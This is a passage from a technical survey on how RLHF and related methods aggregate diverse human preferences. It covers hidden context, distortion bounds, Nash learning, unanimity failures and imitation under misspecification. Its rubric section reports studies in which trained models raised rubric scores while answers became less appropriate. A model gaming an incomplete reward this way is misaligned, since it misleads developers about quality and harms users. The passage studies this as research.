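The measure r² summarizes how much hidden context matters in a dataset. It is the variance of the mean utilities across responses, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response. If hidden context has no effect, r² is 1.

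Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on options numbered from 0 to 1. An option's utility was its number if that was below 0.8. Otherwise it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. Expected utility therefore rises steadily up to 1, but the Borda count climbs to 0.90 just below 0.8, drops to 0.45 at 0.8, and rises only to 0.55 at 1. An ordinary fit followed the Borda count, as expected from the theorem, and the distributional models correctly showed a wide spread above 0.8.

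Their main experiment, from 2023, used a public dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. At first the hidden context had little effect, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit harm, so a reward model could guess from the prompt which standard applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 adversarial prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response:

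| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by the mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by the 0.01 quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
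| Categorical, scored by the 0.01 quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The 0.01 quantile is the value that a response's utility falls below 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, it lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose a harmful response has a mean utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The harmful response's standard deviation is large because the response is very good by one standard and very bad by the other. It has the higher mean, but its 0.01 quantile is −3.7, compared with 0.03 for the refusal.

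The r² values fit this explanation. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The order is the same, but the mean-and-variance version gave 0.53 on the combined data and the categorical version gave 0.53 on the harmlessness data alone, so r² is useful only for comparing datasets within one version.

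Both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one on the adversarial prompts when scored by their means, so the fair measure of the benefit is the drop from the ordinary model's 25.1% to 13.4%, or from 47 response pairs to 25. That is still a substantial improvement for a method that isn't given the standard behind each rating. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how a policy trained against these quantiles would behave.

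The method wouldn't help the low-income students. The message wins 20% of comparisons, and the normal formula can produce 20% only if it has the lower mean. Scoring by a low quantile makes this worse, since the message has a bad outcome (−1) for most users. Such scoring works on the adversarial prompts because the overlooked standard there is a warning, whereas in the grant example it is a large benefit. To know which case applies, a developer has to look at the responses with a wide spread, which Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend.

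### Recording the context

A reward model that takes the context as an input no longer has to average over it. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the task into identifying the context and judging the responses given that context. Let Δ(z) be how much better one response is than another in context z, and p(z) the probability of that context. With hats for the learner's estimates, the error in the average preference is at most

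sum of p(z) × |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + sum of |Δ̂(z)| × |p(z) − p̂(z)|.

Suppose the learner knows that the grant message is worth 10 to low-income students and −1 to others, but thinks that only 10% of users have low incomes. The first sum is zero and the second is 10 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.1, which is exactly the error, since the learner values the message at 0.1 instead of 1.2. This is graceful degradation, because the harm grows in proportion to the mistake about the context. The learner does need to know how strongly each group feels, which Pitis and colleagues get by assuming that choices within a context follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A chatbot that knows each user's income only needs to know which response each group prefers.

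One test of whether models use context has them choose between two responses, where the right choice reverses when the context changes. Without the context, every model scored about 50%, as expected. With a one-sentence criterion, existing models scored between 68% and 93%, and a small model trained on such pairs reached 98.5%. But several models largely ignored unusual instructions. When told to prefer bad answers, one version of Llama 3 still chose the normally better answer 70% of the time. These models all date from 2024 or earlier.

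Later work trains reward models to follow written criteria in general. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 150 written principles, such as a preference for clear language without jargon, and tested it on 50 others. It ordered 81.9% of response pairs correctly. When they removed the principles from both training and use, accuracy fell to 67.4%. Three ordinary reward models scored between 63% and 71%. A consensus of four language models supplied the correct orderings for the test, and people then screened those orderings. A similar consensus supplied the training labels, so the reward model may have partly learned the judging habits of the language models behind them.

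Wang and colleagues took their criteria from people. They started with written comments by more than 7,000 annotators and used a language model to extract principles that a response either meets or doesn't, such as clarity or accuracy. They kept a principle only if the other annotators of the same response had raised something similar, which reduced 1.2 million candidates to about 100,000. The resulting reward model reads a principle and scores a response by how much more likely it considers "yes" than "no". On three benchmarks, they compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses:

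| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Principle chosen for each type of question | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Accuracy as the principle throughout | 81.9 | 70.9 | not reported |

The last row matters because someone has to choose the principle, and the Bradley-Terry model is not given one. With one fixed principle, the advantage on JudgeBench fell from 7.4 points to 2.0, so most of the gain there came from telling the model the purpose of each question. On RM-Bench, most of the gain remained.

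They also trained Qwen3-32B against a principle-following reward model. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult chatbot requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training against the Bradley-Terry model. This comparison isolates the effect of the principles less well, because the principle-following model in this test also reasoned before giving a score. The policy's input did not include the principles, so it could only learn responses that do well across them. A chatbot that should behave differently for different users needs the context in its input too.

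### Information about the user

Developers rarely have a written list of what each user wants, but they often have the user's history. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers in which both are good by general standards but only one meets the user's own criteria. Without user information, the best reward model picked that answer 75.9% of the time in its best subject area. Given the user's true criteria, the same model scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. This gap probably exaggerates what a developer could gain, because the researchers had instructed a model to follow those criteria when writing the right answers and avoid them when writing the wrong ones.

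Histories were much harder to use than criteria. Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues pasted past questions into the input of standard reward models. It recovered, and often exceeded the level without any history, after they trained a separate model to turn the history into explicit criteria first. Fine-tuning on profiles helped in 12 of 15 tests with one base model but gave mixed results with another.

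Pitis and colleagues had some success inferring a profile from choices. Inferring it from 32 of a simulated user's comparisons raised accuracy on new comparisons from 53% to 76%, close to the 80% reached with the true profile. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also tries to infer a person's criteria from a few comparisons, and finds that simply giving a model the pairs as examples isn't enough.

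A model can change its judgment when it sees a user's profile without using the profile well. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compared responses written with and without a user's profile. An evaluator who couldn't see the profile preferred the response written without it in 62.5% of cases, and this fell to 54.8% when the evaluator saw the true profile. Scrambling the profile removed only 57% of that shift, so the other 43% came from the presence of profile text rather than from what it said about the user. Responses written with the profile won 62.8% of comparisons for expressive users but only 39.5% for silent ones.

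### Criteria that leave something out

Written criteria raise the same problem as the robot with a missing feature. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion, so anything not on the list has a weight of zero. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that explicit criteria make a reward easier to audit, but that policies may exploit incomplete ones.

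*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. A model was trained on medical questions, with a strong model checking its answers against each criterion in a rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same class of models preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared answers without the rubric. The checking was accurate enough that the rubric itself was the likely cause. The trained model met more of the rubric's criteria, but its answers could become less precise, relevant or concise.

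*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that, in clinical consultations, training raised rubric coverage by five points. Appropriateness, which the researchers measured with criteria held out from training, fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. A developer who looked only at the rubric score would have seen a modest improvement. The same pattern appeared at both model sizes and in every run.

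Overall comparisons are less vulnerable to this, because a person choosing between two answers can respond to qualities that nobody thought to list. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) uses such preferences to find the missing criteria and add them to the rubric. In chat, science and medicine, this generally produced better answers than training on a single reward or on a sum of several rewards. But if the preferences come from people with different purposes, the recovered criteria will favor whatever wins the most comparisons, and may still omit a criterion that matters greatly to a few users.

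## Many annotators and one reward

Recording the purpose of every comparison doesn't help when people want different things. RLHF still fits one reward to all their choices, and that reward ranks responses by Borda count, which ignores how strongly anyone feels. The examples in the previous section assumed that people always pick the response they prefer. Real choices are noisier, and people choose less consistently when they care less, so a learner can use the noise to recover some, but not all, of the information about how strongly they feel.

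### How comparisons lose intensity

Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and everyone follows the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 5. Of all users, 60% prefer answer A to answer B by 0.3, and the other 40% prefer B by 0.744. Someone in the majority picks A 81.8% of the time, and someone in the minority picks it 2.4% of the time. Overall, A wins

0.6 × 0.818 + 0.4 × 0.024 = 50%

of the comparisons. The learner sees a tie, although B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 0.744 − 0.6 × 0.3, or about 0.12.

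The minority's preference is 2.5 times as strong as the majority's, but this raises the chance of picking the preferred answer only from 82% to 98%. If choice probabilities were linear in the difference in utility, we could calculate differences in average utility exactly from win rates. The Bradley-Terry curve is nearly linear for weak preferences but flattens for strong ones, so strong preferences count for less than they should.

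Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to a method's own. A distortion of 2 means that the method might deliver only half of what was possible. They prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

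even with unlimited users. This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10, so for large β it is about β/2.

The proof uses a population in which each answer wins half its comparisons against every other. At β = 5, about 2.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. The few strong preferences exactly balance the many weak ones. The special answer has an average utility of 0.0247 and the others have 0.0098, a ratio of 2.53. But the special answer can't be identified from the comparisons, and with many answers a guess will almost certainly be wrong.

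More consistent people make the problem worse. When someone's β is low, we can learn a lot about how much she cares from how often she errs. But someone with a very high β hardly ever errs, so her choices show only which answer she prefers.

To get a realistic figure, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a user picks the worst response over the best one 1% of the time. Then β is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34, so even the best method might deliver only 43% of the achievable average utility. This is a worst case, and it depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. If every response were worth at least 0.5 to everyone, no method could have a ratio above 2.

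### Choosing by lottery

One method attains this limit exactly. It is called Nash learning from human feedback, and it applies an old voting rule, maximal lotteries, to language models. The rule is easiest to see when a group's preferences run in a circle. Suppose users make no errors and rank three answers as follows:

| Share of users | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | B | C |
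| 40% | B | C | A |
| 40% | C | A | B |

A beats B with 60% of the votes, B beats C with 60%, and C beats A with 80%. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majorities form a Condorcet cycle, which no scores can reproduce. On average C wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and A wins 40%, so a fitted reward ranks C first. A policy fully optimized for that reward always answers C, although 60% of users prefer B to C.

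A maximal lottery is a random mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. Here it gives A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%. Against C, this mix wins 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the time, and it also wins exactly half the time against A and against B. B gets the largest share because it is the only answer that beats C. If its share were smaller, always answering C would beat the mix.

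If one answer beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always picks that answer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such an answer exists whenever there is no cycle. It is less clear how common cycles are among real users. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that even with three annotators, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. But real people's preferences may be more alike than the preferences assumed in that result.

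Nobody can list every possible response to a prompt, so Nash learning approximates the lottery by self-play, as Halpern and colleagues describe. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people prefer. Then, without fitting a reward, they train the policy to win comparisons against responses from its own earlier versions. They can apply a KL penalty to both sides.

The proof that Nash learning attains the limit is short. At β = 5 it goes as follows:

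1. With utilities between 0 and 1, two straight lines enclose the Bradley-Terry curve. It follows that the win rate of X over Y, minus one half, is at most 1.25 × (average utility of X) − 0.493 × (average utility of Y).
2. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any policy that the KL limit allows, including the one with the highest average utility.
3. So 1.25 × (average utility of the Nash policy) is at least 0.493 × (the best average utility), and the ratio between the two averages is at most 1.25/0.493, or 2.53.

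The argument doesn't depend on the reference policy, on the KL limit or on how often each pair appears in the data.

Nash learning has a good worst case, but it can still do worse than RLHF in some cases. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for Nash learning with an example in which five people choose a color. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins 7 pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF favors red, although three of the five like blue best. A maximal lottery picks blue. But if each person's favorite is worth 1, the middle color 0.5 and the last 0, red averages 0.7 and blue 0.6, so Borda count found the better compromise. Nash learning also wouldn't have helped the low-income students in the earlier example of a message about college grants, because with only two options it follows the majority.

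### When RLHF does much worse

Gölz and colleagues prove that without a KL limit the distortion of RLHF is at least about β when β is large, twice that of Nash learning, and at most about β²/4. DPO has the same distortion because in this model it produces the same policy. A KL limit changes the picture, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. (Developers usually set a penalty instead of a limit, but every policy trained with a penalty is also the best one within some limit.)

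Their proof uses three answers. With β = 5, the following numbers work:

| | Share of users | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for the minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Comparisons won against C | | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

Suppose C appears in the comparisons 200 times as often as A or B. Almost all of the learner's data about A and B then comes from comparisons with C. Both nearly always lose, but B loses slightly less often because the minority always chooses it, so B gets the higher reward. When people compare A and B directly, A wins 71% of the time, but these comparisons are too rare to change the fit.

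Without a KL limit this error is harmless, since C has the highest reward and is also the best answer. But suppose the reference policy almost never produces C and splits its probability evenly between A and B. Under a KL limit of log 2, the trained policy can move entirely to A or entirely to B, but it can't produce C much more often. RLHF moves it to B, which gives an average utility of 0.03, while A would have given 0.194, or 6.5 times as much. At β = 10, if C dominates the comparisons even more, a minority of 0.02% is enough to put B ahead of A, even though A is then about 500 times as good.

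The loss grows exponentially because the majority's chance of picking A or B over C shrinks exponentially as β rises. An ever smaller minority can then determine which of A and B loses to C less often. Nash learning avoids this problem because it compares only policies within the KL limit, where the result depends on how A and B compare directly.

The example only works if the comparisons are mostly about an answer the reference policy hardly ever gives. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) show that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They analyze RLHF with the learned reward clipped to a fixed range. Let B* be a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response occurs in the comparisons and how often the reference policy produces it. In a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion grows as β × B*, up to logarithmic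 factors. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant. They conclude that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users disagree.

The two results are consistent, and which one applies depends on where the comparisons came from. In the standard pipeline, the reference model generates the responses that people compare, so the distributions match at the start. A developer who reuses comparisons of other models' responses has less protection, but could check for a mismatch before training.

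Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF can have unlimited distortion at any β if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. The choice of pairs then determines which comparisons the fit gets right. They note that this could affect Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranked language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, because it deliberately showed new and highly ranked models more often.

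### Overruling a unanimous preference

All of these results let the learner give each response any score. In that case, a response that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this minimal guarantee, called unanimity or Pareto optimality, can fail if the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features. Developers use such a reward when they freeze a language model and train only a final layer on top.

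Suppose annotators compare four answers on detail and accuracy, both measured relative to answer C. Two thirds of the annotators like both qualities and count accuracy ten times as much as detail. The others want answers as short as possible and ignore accuracy. Everyone compares every pair without error, and a Bradley-Terry fit with β = 1 gives detail a weight of 0.21 and accuracy a weight of 0.38:

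| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.02 | −0.014 |

D is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate than C, so both groups prefer it, but the fitted reward ranks it below C. The reward would rank D higher only if its weight on accuracy were more than five times its weight on detail. That change would slightly improve the fit on C and D, but it would worsen the fit by more on the five pairs that people disagree about.

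Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute this to a limit on the size of the weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large difference in reward in either direction increases the loss, which keeps the weights small. Common comparisons and pairs whose features differ a lot then have the most influence on the weights, while a unanimous preference between two similar answers has little.

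A more flexible reward doesn't necessarily fix this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable bounds on their parameters. For a polynomial of degree d, their example uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The failure requires the class to be small compared with the variety of responses, which is always true for a language model.

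These theorems are stronger evidence that the guarantee is missing than that the harm is large. In the proofs for linear and polynomial rewards, as in the table above, the two responses in the reversed pair have nearly identical features. Large groups of annotators are also rarely unanimous. But Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the "voters" can be written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and unanimity is common when there are only two or three. A reward trained on such judgments could favor a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

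Ge and colleagues also consider rules that use only the majority's choice on each pair of responses. When the majority preferences are consistent and a linear reward can express them, some of these rules match them, but all of the rules can contradict a unanimous preference. To fix this, they propose a rule that builds a ranking from the top. At each position, it picks the response that wins the most pairwise majority votes, among those that a linear reward can place there without contradicting any unanimous preference. The rule runs in polynomial time, but they assume that each annotator's ranking can be reproduced by some weighted sum of the features.

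Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. They let each response deviate from the linear reward by its own correction, and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. A new response has no correction, so a deployed model can use only the linear part, and they therefore also penalize that part for each pair it gets wrong. On real data from a deliberation experiment, their linear reward had 16.12% fewer violations than a Bradley-Terry fit. They also report an incorrect parameter value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, which can be corrected without changing the theorem.

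Changing the data may be simpler. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in all directions equally often. Real comparisons won't meet these conditions, though a developer could get closer by reweighting the comparisons. Even under these conditions, the reward can contradict a consistent majority.

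### Counting the same answer twice

The makeup of the data matters even when the reward can take any form. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a direct answer first, a hedged answer second and a refusal third. Another 25% rank the hedged answer first, the direct answer second and the refusal third, and the remaining 15% rank the hedged answer first, the refusal second and the direct answer third. The direct answer wins 72.5% of its comparisons and the hedged answer wins 70%, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts the direct answer first.

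Adding a second refusal that says the same thing in other words raises the direct answer's win rate to 76.7% and the hedged answer's to 80%. The hedged answer now ranks first, although nobody's opinion of the two has changed. It gains more because every annotator prefers it to both refusals.

Language models produce such near-duplicates, or clones, all the time. Halpern and colleagues report a repair by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who prove that standard reward learning is sensitive to clones and that a weighted version isn't. It works as follows:

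1. Represent each response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together.
2. Give each response a weight equal to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data.
3. Multiply the loss on each comparison by the weights of both responses, and add a small penalty on large rewards.

Two nearly identical refusals split one region. If the three kinds of answer cover equal regions, each refusal gets a weight of one sixth, and the direct answer ranks first again.

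The guarantee assumes that a small move in the response space changes people's choices only slightly. Whether that holds depends on how the developer measures distance. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character, so a measure based on wording would treat them as near-duplicates, although one might kill the patient. The developer no longer has to find duplicates, but must specify which differences matter, and leaving a feature out of the distance measure can do as much damage as leaving it out of a reward.

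Maximal lotteries are immune to exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy, however close to the original, can still change the lottery's probabilities.

### One annotator per comparison

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well in practice, despite failing many tests from voting theory, because developers usually collect only one label per comparison. If exactly one person judges each pair, each response's win rate against another is 0% or 100%. An unrestricted fit then ranks responses by how many pairs they win, which is known as Copeland's voting rule. They prove that RLHF fitted to such labels ranks a response first if it wins all its comparisons, and reproduces the labels' ranking if they form a consistent one.

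This is correct, but it is a weaker defense than it seems, because each "majority" is one person. Suppose 60% of users prefer a certain response to each of eight others, and eight annotators each judge one of those pairs independently. The chance that all eight labels favor that response is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. If one annotator ranks all nine responses instead, the winner is that annotator's favorite. The theorem therefore shows that RLHF is faithful to its labels, but not whether the labels represent the users. A real reward model also shares parameters across prompts, so it probably averages over many annotators, which would bring it back toward Borda count.

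Xiao and colleagues also suggest that developers who collect several labels per pair take a majority vote on each pair first, then fit the reward to the results. With complete rankings and an unrestricted reward, this satisfies unanimity and all the majority tests they consider. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already do this. But a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same label, so the method discards what little information the win rates gave about the intensity of preferences.

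Another defense is possible when annotators disagree because some of them are wrong. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, assume that there is one correct objective and M sources of labels, such as annotators or automated judges. Over K rounds of training, the choice probabilities of each source may differ from the correct ones by at most ω in total. Their algorithm gives suspect comparisons less weight, and its total loss is of order

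√(K/M) + ω.

With K = 10,000, M = 25 and ω = 50, this is 20 + 50 = 70, ignoring constants and logarithms. Adding sources shrinks only the first term, and no method can avoid the second. Performance still degrades gracefully, since a constant bias of 0.01 per round adds a loss of order 0.01 per round. Pooling all labels as if they were correct can produce a loss as large as ω√K, or 5,000. But graceful degradation requires a correct answer for the sources to deviate from, and people who want different things don't provide one.

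### Asking each person more

Gölz and colleagues' lower bound assumes one comparison per user. Additional comparisons help only if the method uses information about which answers came from the same person. RLHF and Nash learning don't use it, so their limit of about β/2 remains however many comparisons each user makes.

These links can distinguish between two populations that both split evenly between A and B. In the first, everybody is indifferent. In the second, half the people prefer A by one point and half prefer B by one point. If each person answers the question twice, with independent errors and β = 5, people in the first population repeat their answer 50% of the time, and people in the second repeat theirs 98.7% of the time.

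Asking people the same question twice can fail to show which answer is better. In the example at the start of this section, where B was better by 0.12, 40% of people would pick A twice and 40% would pick B twice. The difference appears only if they are asked a third time, when 33% would pick A every time and 38% would pick B every time. In practice people would remember their earlier answers, so different questions are more useful than repeated ones.

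Halpern and colleagues report two such results for utilities that are linear in known features, one by Chidambaram and colleagues and one by Ge and colleagues. In both, a single comparison per person is not enough to choose by egalitarian standards, but under mild conditions two comparisons per person identify the full mix of preferences in the population. A developer could then optimize any measure of welfare. The main difficulty is record-keeping, since the dataset has to show which comparisons came from the same person.

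Asking people to pick the best of three responses also reveals more than asking them to compare two. Suppose half of one population ranks A, B, C in that order and the other half ranks them in reverse. In a second population, all six rankings are equally common. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 in both populations. But when asked for the best of three, nobody in the first population picks B, while a third of the second does. Halpern and colleagues cite work by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showing that, under suitable conditions, best-of-three questions identify a population's utilities almost completely. They also mention response times, which can indicate how strongly someone feels without an extra question.

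These results rely on structural assumptions, such as linear utilities, so a missing feature is again a risk. But they show that the β/2 limit comes from how developers collect the data, not from a limit on what people can reveal.

### Whether to maximize the average

Distortion measures a method against the highest average utility, but not everyone agrees that maximizing average utility is the right aim. The usual defense is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a group's preferences between gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites this theorem as a reason to consider only weighted sums of utilities.

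The theorem doesn't imply that the weights are equal or provide a way to put two people's utilities on the same scale. It also assumes the independence axiom for the group, which rules out valuing a fair chance for its own sake, as in the earlier example of an aid truck that serves one of two villages.

An egalitarian alternative is to maximize Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities (it shares only a name with Nash learning). Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second, so Nash welfare favors the first.

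The aim can change what counts as a loss. In the population behind the β/2 limit, the policy with the highest average utility always gives the special answer, which is worth nothing to 97.5% of users. A policy that maximizes the product of expected utilities would instead give that answer 2.5% of the time, matching the share of users who want it.

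## Networks that cannot represent the target policy

A developer can know exactly how a system should behave and still train a network that cannot behave that way, because the network's policy class (the set of policies its possible parameter settings produce) does not contain the intended policy. Training then produces a substitute, and two substitutes that fit the data about equally well can differ greatly in how much harm they do.

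### Copying an expert the learner cannot match

In imitation learning, a learner tries to match an expert's performance using recordings of the expert's states and actions, without seeing a reward. Much of the theory assumes that the expert's policy is in the learner's policy class. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why it often isn't. A self-driving car may not recognize the hand gestures that human drivers respond to at an intersection. Engineers often train walking robots to copy an expert that had information available only in simulation. A humanoid robot moves differently from the person it copies, and even two robots of the same model differ because of wear and manufacturing flaws.

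In such cases, copying each action as closely as possible can be a poor choice. Suppose an expert walks along a ledge of 100 steps to earn 1 point, while a longer path earns 0.9. The learner is slightly less steady, and at each step on the ledge it has a 1% chance of falling and earning nothing. If it copies the expert, it gets across 37% of the time and earns 0.37 on average, less than half of what the longer path earns. It can't learn about this risk from recordings of the expert, who never fell.

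Espinosa-Dice and colleagues first ask what is possible if computation is free. Their tournament method assumes that the learner knows how often each policy in its class would visit each state and take each action there. It works as follows:

1. For each pair of policies, find the test function, with values between −1 and 1, whose average differs most between the two.
2. For each policy, compare its average on all of these functions with the expert's average in the recordings, and note the largest gap.
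3. Choose the policy whose largest gap is smallest.

If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and γ is the discount factor, then with high probability

loss ≤ 3/(1 − γ) × misfit + statistical error,

where the misfit is the total difference in visit frequencies between the expert and the nearest policy in the class. The 3 comes from a short argument. Call the misfit m. With unlimited data, the nearest policy has a largest gap of at most m, so the chosen policy does too. The chosen policy and the nearest one therefore differ by at most 2m, and the nearest one is m away from the expert, which makes 3m in total.

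At γ = 0.99 the factor is 300, but total reward can be as high as 100, so the loss as a share of the maximum reward is at most three times the misfit. A small misfit therefore causes only a small loss. The bound doesn't help in the ledge example, because even the learner's ledge-walking policy, which is the nearest to the expert's, has a misfit of about 0.7 due to the falls, and three times that is more than the whole reward.

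The method is also impractical because it compares every pair of policies. A class of a million policies has about 500 billion pairs, and the class that a neural network defines is far larger. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound by Jia and colleagues that rules out a method that is efficient in every case. For a horizon of H steps and any number of policies up to 2^H, there is a class of that size and a family of environments in which a learner needs a number of queries proportional to the number of policies to get within 1/4 of the best result. This is true even if the learner can ask how well the expert would do after any given action. An efficient method therefore must assume more about the class and the environment.

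### Practicing from states the learner can reach

The practical algorithm in the same paper lets the learner practice in the environment, so it can find out which of its mistakes hurt its performance most. The algorithm alternates between finding a reward under which the expert does better than the learner has done so far and improving the learner's policy for that reward. Exploring every route from the beginning could take exponentially long, so the learner starts from a chosen set of states. Earlier methods took these states from the expert's recordings.

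To see when this works, take the expert's states and the learner's current policy. Some improvement would be possible if the learner could take any action in each state, and a smaller one may be possible with the policies in its class. Let ε be the largest difference between the two, over all policies in the class and all rewards under consideration. With unlimited expert data, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that

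loss ≤ H × ε + optimization error + reward-search error,

where more practice and more rounds of training reduce the last two terms. The misfit term grows linearly with the horizon. Plain copying can do worse, with errors that grow with the square of the horizon, because one early slip can lead to unfamiliar states where the learner errs at every remaining step.

The bound is informative only if ε is below 1, because total reward can't exceed H, but the paper's condition allows any constant. For example, with H = 100 and ε = 0.05, the learner loses at most 5 points out of 100. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also acknowledge that ε doesn't measure whether a policy can recover from a mistake, which is the difficulty on a ledge.

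Practicing from the expert's states makes less sense if the learner can't reach them. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from midair but be unable to jump that high. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add states from other recordings, such as those of a similar robot performing less well. Ideally, the added states cover those that the best policy in the learner's class would visit. The misfit term remains linear in H. However, the theorem only weakly supports adding these states, because apart from any change in ε, they improve the bound only when expert recordings are scarce.

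The experiments are stronger evidence. In the first, a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze, but a barrier kept it from taking the expert's route. The expert could earn 1.0, while the robot had to go the other way around and could earn at most 0.9. The researchers compared three starting points for practice: the entrance, states the expert visited, and states visited by the best policy available to the learner. Across 10 random seeds, the robot solved the maze only when it practiced from the third. In the second experiment, each attempt ended after 50 steps, so the learner could never reach the second half of the expert's route. Practicing from states the learner could reach also sped up learning in this experiment, over 5 seeds, but the advantage was smaller.

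They also changed the learner's body by making some parts 29% to 50% larger and shifting the range of some joints. This made it physically impossible to place the learner in the expert's states, but practice from states recorded with the new body was faster than practice from the start.

In these tests of reachability and body shape, the reachable states came from a policy already optimized for the learner's situation. A developer who had such a policy would have little need to train another. In the blocked maze, the learned reward was also restricted to the robot's position along one axis, so taking a different route didn't count as failing to imitate. The researchers had to decide that progress mattered and the route didn't, and the learner couldn't have inferred this from the recordings.

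### Errors that grow with the length of a text

Language models also learn by imitation. In next-token prediction, the expert is whatever produced the training text, and each action is the next token. The standard objective, log loss, adds up the negative log-probability the model gives each token. This sum is the negative log-probability of the whole text, so minimizing it selects the candidate model that makes the complete training texts most probable.

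If the true distribution is among the candidates, this works equally well for short and long texts. Rohatgi and colleagues cite a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 log(number of candidates / δ) / n,

where n is the number of training texts. The Hellinger distance measures how much two distributions over whole texts differ. For any quality score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is below the expert's by at most this distance. With a million candidates, a million texts and δ = 1%, that is about 0.006, whether the texts have ten tokens or ten thousand.

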